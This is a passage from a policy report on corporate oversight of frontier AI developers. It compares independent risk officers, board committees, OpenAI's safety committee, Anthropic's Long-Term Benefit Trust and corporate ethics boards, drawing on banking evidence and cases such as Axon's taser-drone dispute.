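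The Code compares well on resources and is the only one of the four to mention computing power, but it is much weaker than bank law on removal and pay. None of the four specifies who appoints the overseer. This is a gap because protection against dismissal does little if the chief executive always appoints loyal people.

According to *DSA Recital 99*, very large platforms should have an independent compliance function because their systems are complex and present systemic risks to society. These reasons apply at least as well to the developers of the most capable AI models, but the Code's drafters had a weaker legal basis.

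A signatory can adopt the missing protections voluntarily. A rule that only the supervising directors can remove the chief risk officer would burden Larkfield very little. Google and Microsoft must already have a protected head of compliance for their search engines, so they can hardly argue that such protection is unworkable.

### How the protected officers fare

Legal protection does not guarantee independence in practice. In 2023, data protection authorities in 25 countries and institutions examined the position of data protection officers, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) combined the results in *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The authorities received more than 17,000 responses, according to the Irish Computer Society's notice *EDPB Adopts Report on the Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The authorities found that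 some officers had too few resources, had conflicting roles or did not report to top management, although Article 38 of the GDPR covers all three problems.

*EDPB coordinated enforcement sheds light on DPO compliance*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cautions that the pattern of participation may have skewed these findings somewhat. Either the officer or the organisation could also fill in the authorities' questionnaire, and an organisation is unlikely to report that it interferes with its own officer, so interference could be more common than the findings suggest.

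The EDPB recommends some simple remedies that would also suit an AI developer. The organisation and the officer can set out her duties and working conditions in an engagement letter, and she should be able to collect evidence if someone interferes with her work. The board also suggests a template for reporting to top management at least once a year. These remedies all create records that a regulator could check. For example, it could ask Larkfield for the last four reports its risk officer sent to the directors, and if there were only two, it might conclude that she was not reporting regularly.

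### The case for independence, step by step

The argument for giving AI developers independent overseers has four premises:

1. People whose rewards depend on launches accept too much risk.
2. Separating the assessors from those people reduces the problem.
3. Separated assessors still learn what they need to know.
4. Their findings change decisions.

If any of these is false, independence achieves little.

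Launch rewards have a close parallel in banking, where traders and executives can earn bonuses from bets that usually pay off but occasionally ruin the bank. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) found that severe share-price losses were greater at American banks where the chief executive's pay was more sensitive to volatility, although this is a simple correlation. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that AI developers face similar pressures. Pausing a model because its safeguards are inadequate would be extremely costly, so the people involved have strong incentives to find the safeguards adequate. They may play down worrying test results without noticing.

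AI researchers are not traders, and many of them worry about AI risk. Sincere concern may reduce this bias, but it would be surprising if it removed it. Most researchers also own shares that a catastrophe would make worthless, but a shareholder can lose only the value of the shares, while most of the harm from systemic risk would fall on people outside the company. The losses from a delay are also immediate and certain, whereas a disaster after any particular launch is unlikely. Of the four premises, this one seems the most secure.

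Separating the assessors could backfire, because people may take more risks when they believe somebody else is watching. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues describe work by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer and attributed this to "moral licensing". Derivative use is an imperfect measure of risk-taking, because banks also use derivatives to protect themselves. Still, a head of product could plausibly check less carefully if a testing team will look at everything later. The Code reduces this danger by leaving ownership of the risks with the heads of research and product, who can't hand it over to the risk officer. It does less to address the shares that assessors often hold in the company, just as other employees do.

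Assessors who are separate from the development team also get less information. Schuett reports one criticism of the three lines model, that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show. At an AI developer, the people training a new model are the first to discuss its odd behaviour, and a separate team may hear about it weeks later or never. But an AI assessor, unlike a bank's risk manager, can take a copy of the model and test it herself. She needs the version without safeguards, enough computing power and the records of earlier tests. Rights of access can therefore solve much of the problem, though they won't help her if she doesn't know what to look for.

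The last premise is the most doubtful for a company that does only what the Code requires. Ellul and Yerramilli consider the possibility that banks appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors but give them no real power. An AI developer could do the same, since none of the Code's four responsibilities includes a power to stop a release. The risk officer's findings can still have an effect, because directors can replace a chief executive who ignores warnings, and a written warning makes a release harder to defend to the AI Office afterwards. But the findings must reach the directors and the AI Office unedited, and the Code does not guarantee the risk officer a way to reach the directors.

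### What the banking studies found

Banks are the best source of evidence because they have had risk officers for decades and publish a lot about them. Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the assets of the US banking system at the end of 2007. They built an index of the strength of risk management from six items:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer;
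- whether the officer was an executive;
- whether the officer was among the five highest-paid executives;
- the officer's pay, excluding shares and options, relative to the chief executive's;
- whether an independent director on the risk committee had experience in banking or finance;
- whether the committee met more often than the average.

The main measure of risk was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7% a day. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year went with lower tail risk in the next. The raw correlation between the two was negative but not statistically significant, so the longer-run result depends on adjusting for differences between banks, such as size.

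It is hard to infer from this that strong risk management made the banks safer. A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also hire a powerful risk officer, without the officer causing the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence of this, since banks that had high tail risk in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in the following decade. They compared each bank with itself over time to account for stable differences in culture, but a bank may still become more cautious after a bad year and then both cut its risks and strengthen its risk management. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes can't explain the whole result, but the researchers concede that the explanations are very difficult to separate.

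*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) was better able to isolate cause, because a law forced some banks to change. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. The study covered 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared banks that had to create these functions with banks that were subject to the law but already had them. If the functions reduce risk, risk should have fallen more in the first group.

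The committees had no effect on risk, and there was weak evidence that the risk officers increased it. Risk fell after the law passed, but not because of these two requirements. Drexel LeBow, the business school of one of the researchers, adds that banks also paid more attention to risk after the law, again not because of the requirements. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, the later journal version by Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, reaches the same overall result.

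This evidence on cause is stronger than the earlier study's, but it has limits. Banks had until 2015 to comply, and the 2019 study counted results only from the year after a bank complied, so banks that waited until the deadline contributed no results. The researchers also compared banks just above and just below the size thresholds, but there were too few banks near the $50 billion threshold to do this for risk officers, according to a summary of the journal version (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2023). The finding on committees is therefore better supported than the finding on officers.

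The two studies are compatible because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how senior, well paid and active the overseers were, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether they existed. A post that a bank creates under legal pressure may have little of the seniority that the index measures. If so, a developer that fills the Code's four posts reluctantly should expect little from them.

Neither study measured independence very directly. By the distinctions above, Ellul and Yerramilli's index mostly measures authority and expertise, although they describe it as a measure of "strength and independence". Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not establish from public documents whether risk officers reported directly to the chief executive and the risk committee, as the law required. The closest evidence is a study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, which Balasubramanyan and colleagues summarise.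 It linked a risk officer reporting to the board with higher share returns in 2007 and 2008, but found that merely having a risk committee made no difference. This offers mild support for rules on reporting lines.

These studies concern losses to banks and their shareholders. Systemic risk from AI is mainly a risk to other people, and an arrangement that protects shareholders might not protect them. The studies justify some scepticism about job titles, but they can't show how much safer an independent risk officer would make an AI developer.

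### Two flawed officers

Suppose Larkfield has to choose between two candidates for chief risk officer, each on terms it cannot change. Anna would report directly to the board, which alone could dismiss her, but she could not see the results of model evaluations. Ben would see everything, but he would receive a large bonus for each launch.

Ben is useful to the directors despite his bonus. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models Larkfield wants to release are dangerous, and that Ben recognises all of them but admits it only half the time because of the bonus. He stops five dangerous models and approves the other 95, of which five are dangerous. Anna has no information, so if the directors relied on her and released the models as planned, all ten dangerous ones would go out. The directors can also work out that the bonus biases Ben towards approval, so they should believe him when he calls a model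 dangerous, because he is acting against his own interest.

The answer changes if the directors react to what they don't know. Suppose Anna honestly tells them that she has no idea whether a model is safe, and they hire outside testers, who catch eight of the ten dangerous models. Two are then released. With Ben, the directors hear "safe" from a well-informed officer and see no need for outside tests, so five are released. Ben is the better choice unless Anna's ignorance would prompt the directors to act.

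The defects also differ in how easily Larkfield could repair them. The board could quickly replace Ben's bonus with a higher salary. Fixing Anna's problem requires the research staff's continuing cooperation, and they can comply slowly or send her only summaries. However, she has strong reasons to complain about it, unlike Ben, who has strong reasons to keep quiet about his.

Larkfield would breach the Code if it hired Anna on these terms, because Measure 8.2 requires access to information. Ben's bonus would be plainly unacceptable under bank law, but the Code might allow it. Ben has no research or product duties, and his bonus violates no specific requirement, so the AI Office would have to challenge it under the Code's general wording on a balanced approach to risk.

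Shares can give a risk officer the same incentive as a bonus for each launch, which few companies would pay. If a successful launch raises the company's value, the person who decides whether the tests were good enough gains along with every other shareholder. Larkfield could pay its risk officer entirely in salary, but the salary would probably have to be very high, since shares in a fast-growing AI company may be worth more than the pay.

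## Board committees and trusts that oversee the company

A risk officer's warning is of little use if the people who receive it lack the power to act on it. The Code does not list any powers for the body responsible for oversight, so a committee could have this responsibility without being able to change anything.

### Powers at the top

A body that is to oversee systemic risk properly needs to be able to do roughly five things:

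- Obtain reports. It needs test results and incident reports regularly, in a form that the executives have not edited. Without them it won't know when to use its other powers.
- Question staff. A report that a model passed its safety tests may leave out that the testers had three days instead of three weeks. Directors are more likely to learn this by talking to the testers without their manager in the room.
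- Commission reviews. Directors who doubt an answer can pay an outsider to check it, provided that management does not control the money.
- Delay or reverse a release. Delay is the more dependable of the two. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, but a company that has published the model's parameters can't get them back.
- Replace executives, if they hide problems or ignore instructions.

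The Code partly covers the first three through its rule on resources, but it does not give the overseers either of the last two powers.

The full board of an ordinary company already has all five powers, since it can instruct or dismiss the chief executive. A committee has only the powers the board delegates to it, and a body outside the board has only those in its founding documents.

The power to make decisions also differs from the power to choose directors. Suppose Larkfield plans to release a model on Friday, and new tests on Wednesday suggest that it could help someone make a biological weapon. A committee with power over releases can stop it on Thursday. A trust that can only elect directors has to persuade the current directors to act or elect new ones, and by then the model will probably have been released.

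Over several years, the trust may matter more than the committee. Directors choose the chief executive, who influences every release, and directors appointed by a trust have a reason to consider its views even before it makes any threat. The committee has power over releases, but if the chief executive's allies can replace its members, they can appoint people who won't use that power.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

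OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later built a business under it. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the equity but can appoint and remove every director of the company. According to the campaign group Not for Private Gain, OpenAI's original proposal would have left the nonprofit with no more control than any minority shareholder.

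The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in the conversion because they supervise charities. They allowed it in return for commitments, several of which concern the Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI set up this committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. In September 2024 it removed him and made the committee independent, with authority to delay releases. It named four members: Zico Kolter, the chair and a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

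The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places OpenAI's safety committee in the nonprofit instead of the company. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release, according to the Delaware announcement reprinted in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. This makes its power much stronger, because it can act when it decides a rule is too lax, without having to show that executives broke one.

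An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then, as Stokel-Walker explains, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release it. The committee does not normally approve releases but can intervene to stop one, and to do that it must have timely information. The undertakings help by giving the committee's chair the right to observe the company's board.

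The rules on the committee's membership are weaker than its powers. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a commitment that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board. Kolter, the chair, serves only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, is also not a director of the company, but he observes its board without a vote.

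The undertaking permits all the other directors to sit on both boards. Directors on both boards appoint and supervise themselves, and they may find it hard to judge a launch that would be very profitable purely as guardians of a charity. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said of them that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The overlap was already a concern when OpenAI made the deal. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), an expert named Bartlett expected the committee to have a "pretty active role" but thought much depended on how far the boards overlapped and who sat on the committee.

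Another commitment is meant to address the same problem through the directors' legal duties. When the company's directors make decisions on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that very advanced AI benefits humanity. Not for Private Gain (2026) describes this as the most important of the 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained, because it bars directors from weighing shareholders' financial interests in such decisions. However, the commitment does not explicitly cover other matters, such as lobbying, and many decisions are hard to classify. For example, if OpenAI brings a launch forward by two weeks to beat a competitor, and this shortens testing, the executives could call the change a commercial decision and the committee could call it a safety decision.

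The nonprofit must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its governance rights, and the attorneys general have reserved the right to go to court. Few internal overseers have a public authority protecting their powers this way. This protection makes it harder for OpenAI to abolish the committee quietly, but it does not make the committee use its powers.

There seems to be no public record of the committee halting a release. When the attorneys general announced the deal, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A committee may never halt a release because it defers to the executives, or because the executives expect a veto and fix problems first. These look the same from outside, but the committee's minutes would help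 to tell them apart. If they showed that the committee had asked for more tests or stronger safeguards before several launches, it would be hard to call its control illusory. OpenAI doesn't have to publish them, but the AI Office could ask for them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it concluded that this status was not enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that directors of a public benefit corporation may consider the public interest, but only stockholders can elect, remove and sue them. Anthropic therefore created a trust that holds a special class of stock, with the right to elect some of the directors but no right to profits. In 2023, Anthropic said the trust's share of the board would grow to a majority within four years.

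The trust has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) stated when Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined them in July. On the three-part independence test used for Larkfield's risk officer, the trustees do well on personal stake, and the executives can't directly reward or punish them. They do much worse on control over what they examine, because they have few published rights to examine anything.

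Another weakness of the trustees' position is that a trustee who hopes for an executive job at the company has something to gain from staying on good terms with its executives. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. This does not show that he was lenient as a trustee. A rule that trustees must wait two years before joining the company would remove most of the incentive to please its executives.

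#### What the trust elects and receives

The board has seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust was entitled to fill four of them before the company sold shares to the public. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three. Jay Kreps resigned from the fourth in May, and it was still empty in early October. The other directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

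The vacancy left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided if the board had split along these lines over a release. During the months the seat was vacant, the trust had the right to a majority but did not have one, and only an appointment by the trustees could change that.

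The trust must also receive advance notice of certain actions that could greatly change the company. Loops cites the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The trustees could then ask their directors to prevent the action. Anthropic says the trust also advises the board and leadership on increasing the benefits of AI and mitigating its risks.

None of this gives the trust power over a model's release. In 2023 Anthropic expected the trust to stay out of day-to-day decisions and concentrate on extreme events and long-range issues, such as by ensuring that the company's leaders have incentives to evaluate models carefully for catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company's 2026 filing for its share offering explicitly denies the trust authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier,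 a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had not found an explicit requirement in the filing that executives defer even to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

The board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, names its members as Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. The trust put both of them on the board, though in Liddell's case this is an inference.

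#### The founders' vote

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026, and the offering added a second centre of power alongside the trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company that seven co-founders own. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of every director whom the trust does not choose. The public's shares carry the remaining 49.9%, however many Anthropic issues.

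Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that four of the seven members are enough to decide how to cast the Class F vote, since the decision takes a majority. If they can't reach one, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A deadlock is unlikely with seven members but could easily happen with six. The share disappears once the company has had fewer than three of its founders for 90 days.

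The trust and the founders together elect the whole board, which protects Anthropic from shareholders who might want faster releases and fewer tests. But the founders include the chief executive and the president, so the executives have a large say in choosing three of the seven people who supervise them. The trust's control of the board also exempts Anthropic from a stock exchange rule that would require an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that the company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on that committee. An executive who helps select her own supervisors would look unusual under bank law or the Code's model of supervising directors.

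#### How the trust's powers could change

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. Under the arrangement it described in 2023, the trustees could make most changes by agreement with either the board or the other stockholders. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained board seats.

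Anthropic drew criticism for not publishing the thresholds. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had never shown the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. In October 2026, loops found no override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

The trust's power has no end date after the offering, though it can still be amended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the co-founders receive a class of stock that lets them vote only on limited matters.

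Some kind of override is defensible because the trustees choose their own successors. Without one, a trust that became incompetent, or came under the influence of a government or competitor, would be almost impossible to remove. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports an argument by the scholars Fried and Reiter that guardians of a company's mission can harm both investors and the mission. The difficulty is who holds the override, because the trust exists partly to check the executives, and its decisions are most likely to be unpopular with the staff when they are expensive. Requiring a court or an outside authority to agree that the trust had failed would protect against a bad trust without giving the final decision to the people it checks.

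### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Mistral

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so Alphabet's board supervises it. The 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to internal councils that review plans for handling dangerous capabilities, but these are not board committees. Alphabet's audit and compliance committee oversees the group's major risks. In 2024 a shareholder proposed adding AI explicitly to that committee's charter. The board opposed the proposal, and it failed.

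In its 2024 report on responsible AI, Microsoft assigned oversight of the subject to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Its 2025 Frontier Governance Framework leaves decisions on the riskiest models to executives or their delegates. The framework mentions board oversight only in general terms and does not specify whether the committee can stop a release.

Mistral seems to have published nothing about which directors, if any, oversee systemic risk. As a French simplified joint-stock company, it can legally design most of its own governing bodies, so outsiders can't assume that it has a conventional board. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML received a seat on Mistral's strategic committee after investing in 2025, but it is unclear whether that committee supervises risk as well as advising on strategy.

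Oversight may still exist despite this omission. The boards of Alphabet and Microsoft have the ordinary powers of any board, including the power to dismiss the chief executive, and they can ask for test results without a special charter. But AI competes with many other matters for their attention, such as advertising, antitrust cases and self-driving cars at Alphabet, which is a good reason to have a dedicated committee.

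### November 2023

OpenAI's board tested its formal power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. On paper the board was very strong, because it was the nonprofit's board, it controlled the business completely, and no investor could vote its members out.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was returning as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

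One reading is that legal control of an AI company gives little real power when its staff can leave together. The board controlled the company's name, contracts and computers, but much of the value lay in the staff, whom a competitor was ready to hire. Many employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares would have valued the company at about $86 billion. On this view, any overseer who threatens something the staff and investors badly want will lose, whatever the overseer's legal powers.

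Another explanation is that the board handled the dismissal badly. An outside law firm reviewed the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman but acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without letting him respond. They also told the staff little more than that Altman had not been candid, which gave employees little reason to side with the board against a popular chief executive. Directors with a written record, a credible successor and a clear explanation might have kept enough of the staff on their side for the dismissal to last.

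The board also won some concessions despite its defeat. Nobody could legally force the directors to resign, so Altman's supporters had to negotiate with them. Altman returned without a board seat, which he regained only after the investigation, and D'Angelo stayed on as a director.

People also disagree about whether this was a test of safety oversight. The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The two accounts are compatible, because a board that can't rely on what the chief executive tells it about safety may lose trust in him without objecting to any particular model.

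The board was probably both too weak and unprepared to some extent, though a single case can't settle the question. The case suggests that the power to dismiss the chief executive is unusually fragile, because it works only if the staff will work for someone else. Halting a release disrupts staff much less, since they keep their jobs, colleagues and boss and lose a few weeks. The explicit power of OpenAI's present committee to halt releases is therefore an improvement, because it offers a step between doing nothing and starting a crisis. The committee would still be under pressure if a halt lasted for months and cost billions of dollars, and nobody knows how it would respond.

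Anthropic's trust is more exposed to the problem OpenAI's board faced in 2023, because its main power is over who sits on the board. If Anthropic's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, he could appeal to the other founders and the staff, as Altman did to OpenAI's employees. According to Mowshowitz, they would not need to threaten to leave, since together they could outvote the trust. Outside investors have much less formal influence at Anthropic than the founders do, though they could still sell their shares.

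### Whether electing directors counts as oversight

Oversight under the Code means supervising risk processes. A company would therefore probably not meet this condition of the presumption by naming a trust like Anthropic's as its "suitable independent body" if the trust elected most of the directors but did not review any risk processes.

The company could reasonably argue that its trustees fit that phrase, which the Code leaves undefined and which is broad enough to include them. The trustees have no shares in the company, which makes them more independent than most directors. They can also supervise through the directors. If they choose directors who understand AI risk, question them about it every year and replace those who neglect it, the processes may get closer attention than from a committee that meets twice a year. The chapter's rule of interpretation also favours whatever arrangement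 works.

The main objection to treating a trust's election of directors as supervision of risk processes is that shareholders elect directors in every company. If that counted, every company with shareholders would already have an overseer, and the condition would be pointless. A trust that learns about the sale of a model but has no right to see how the company tested it can't tell whether the tests were adequate. A company that gives its trust no authority over management or strategy will also find it awkward to tell the AI Office that the trust supervises how management handles risk.

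The objection is stronger, because a body that never looks at the company's risk processes isn't supervising them, however independent it is. Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction when he calls Anthropic's trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The gap would be easy to close if the trustees received every Model Report and the yearly assessment of the Framework, and had to discuss them with the risk officer. They would then have a good claim to be overseers even without any power over releases, because the Code does not require that power.

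Anthropic probably doesn't need this argument, because its board's safety and risk committee fits the Code's description much better than the trust does. If that committee reviews the company's risk processes, the trust supports it in a way the Code doesn't address, because the trust can remove the committee's two members from the board but the chief executive and the investors cannot. The trust is therefore more useful for protecting the committee's independence than as an overseer itself.

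OpenAI has a committee that reviews safety processes and can stop a release. It clearly performs oversight, but it belongs to the foundation, not the company that sells the models. If that company is the provider, the committee is not strictly a committee of the provider's own directors, and OpenAI would have to present it as a suitable independent body. The AI Office would then have good reason to ask how many of the committee's members also sit on the company's board.

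## Ethics boards and advisory councils

The Code gives "a council or board" as examples of the independent body that may oversee systemic risk instead of a company's directors. Technology companies have experimented with such bodies for years, usually under the name of ethics boards. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, define an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". Its members can be employees or outsiders. It differs from some similar bodies:

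- A board committee consists of directors, who have legal duties to the company and belong to a board that can dismiss the chief executive. Members of an ethics board are usually not directors and have only the powers that a charter or contract gives them.
- A research ethics committee approves or rejects individual studies, mainly to protect the people who take part in them. An ethics board can review a model in a similar way, but it considers everyone the model might harm.
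- Paid advisers each give their own opinion when the company asks for it. An ethics board deliberates and reaches a collective view, so the company can't simply pick the adviser it agrees with.

The name of an ethics board or advisory council is a poor guide to what it does. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, whose name suggests a research ethics committee, oversees the company's human rights policy and helped decide how to release AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins.

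### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They judge each option by whether it would reduce large-scale harm from accidents and misuse, not whether it would protect the company's reputation.

A board could advise the directors, oversee the release of models and research, help with risk assessments, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethics principles and receive reports from whistleblowers. Overseeing releases probably affects risk most directly, since a release is often the last point at which the company can prevent harm. Helping with risk assessments could make the company's own testers less careful, and a board that makes only quick checks won't make up for this. Reviewing risk management adds little at a company with a good internal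 audit function but could add a lot at one without.

The choice of legal structure for an ethics board is mainly between a separate organisation under contract to the company and a group of its employees. A separate organisation is more independent, and the contract can oblige the company to follow the board's decisions. It could also work for several companies and learn from all of them. Employees find out more, and sooner, because they know whom to ask. However, management can disband an internal board at any time, and members who object to a profitable project may damage their careers. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external board with real power, because it would constrain them.

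On membership, they recommend that a special committee choose the first members and the board choose their successors, because a company that makes every appointment can gradually change the board's direction. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. The company's dislike of a decision should never be grounds for removal. Members' time matters as much as their expertise. A board that meets twice a year can discuss a policy but can hardly review the risk management of a company that releases a new model every few months.

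Voting rules can determine whether a board acts at all. If seven members of a ten-person board attend a meeting, four votes are a majority of those present, but a majority of the whole board takes six. The stricter rule makes it more likely that the board will do nothing. This is more dangerous if the company can release a model unless the board objects, because a board that can't agree then lets the release go ahead. If the company needs the board's approval, disagreement delays the release instead.

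An ethics board's decision binds the company only if the company has agreed to this by contract, and even then the board cannot physically stop a release. The worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract, which the company might accept for a model worth billions. A board without binding powers can still publish its advice, and its members can resign in protest. Employees and shareholders may then put pressure on the company.

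Finally, a board needs money, information and access to expertise. Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, for instance through a trust, because a company that pays the board directly can threaten to stop. An external board also depends on the company for most of its information, which the company can withhold, send late or hide in long documents. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to combine several sources, and they expect internal auditors and outside assurance providers to give the most objective information.

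### Google's council of 2019

Google announced an external AI advisory council on 26 March 2019 (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). Its eight members included an economist, a philosopher and a former diplomat. Google planned to hold four meetings that year on questions such as facial recognition, and to publish a summary of the discussions. It closed the council on 4 April, before the first meeting.

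Two of the appointments caused the controversy. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that had argued against legal protections for LGBTQ people. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of Google employees had already protested against their employer's work on military drones. By 1 April, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, had already withdrawn from the council. Nearly 2,500 employees eventually signed the letter.

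The council's membership was the immediate cause of its failure, but its legal structure probably mattered too. It seems not to have been a legal entity separate from Google, which ended it by adding a note above the original announcement. A separate organisation with its own funds and a procedure for removing members could have continued after losing one or two of them.

Even without the dispute, the council would have had little time. Joanna Bryson, one of its members, expected to spend the whole first meeting testing a draft policy on face recognition. She estimated that this was at least a quarter of the time Google wanted from members (Bryson, 2019, *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*). At that rate, the council could have examined about four questions a year.

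### Axon's board and the taser drones

Axon, an American company, makes Tasers and is the dominant supplier of police body cameras in the United States. Its ethics board had considerable influence for several years. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with persuading Axon to keep facial recognition off its products and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting attended. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, provided the board with staff support and research. The board also commissioned a review of the evidence on whether Tasers lead police to use force more often. Policing Project's *Project ION Key Takeaways* describes that evidence as mixed.

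Axon's ethics board spent more than a year considering a Taser-carrying drone. In May 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a narrow trial in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. Later that month, a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced it would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, a use the board had never evaluated.

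Barry Friedman, the former chair of Axon's ethics board, says in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult the board first, as its operating principles required. Nine members resigned on 6 June. Schuett and colleagues count eleven members, but the former members say there were twelve, which matches the number of votes cast.

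Axon paused the project the same day. Smith said he had meant to start a conversation (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*).

The most important choice here was how decisions would be made. The members had accepted that Axon could reject their advice, as it had done before. But Axon had also promised to ask for their advice, and they could not enforce that promise. One possible remedy, short of a binding veto, was a contract requiring Axon to wait 30 days after consulting the board. The members could then have made their case before the announcement, and Smith would still have had the final decision.

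The resignations got a quick result, but members can resign only once. In September 2022 Axon set up a new council, which advises on a limited number of products each year. An Axon executive vice president leads it, and in 2023 The Markup found no reports or operating principles on its website. By then Axon had bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone manufacturer, and it still intended to explore armed robots.

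In December 2025 Axon also began testing facial recognition on police body cameras in Edmonton, Canada, against a watch list of about 7,000 people, Sentinel Colorado reported. Smith described this as early research and said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. New evidence can be a good reason to revisit old advice, but the board that gave the advice no longer existed to judge the evidence, and Friedman was left asking Axon to disclose its evaluations.

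### Meta's Oversight Board

When Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board whose decisions bound a company. It reviews and can overrule Meta's decisions on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram.

Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, which it pays into several years in advance, so it can't quickly cut the board's budget in response to an unwelcome ruling. The trust funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members and provides their services to Meta. Meta keeps some influence because it appoints the trustees. In 2023 the board had an annual budget of $20 million and 22 part-time members, who reportedly earned six-figure salaries. Members are selected by a board committee and serve three-year terms, which the board can renew twice.

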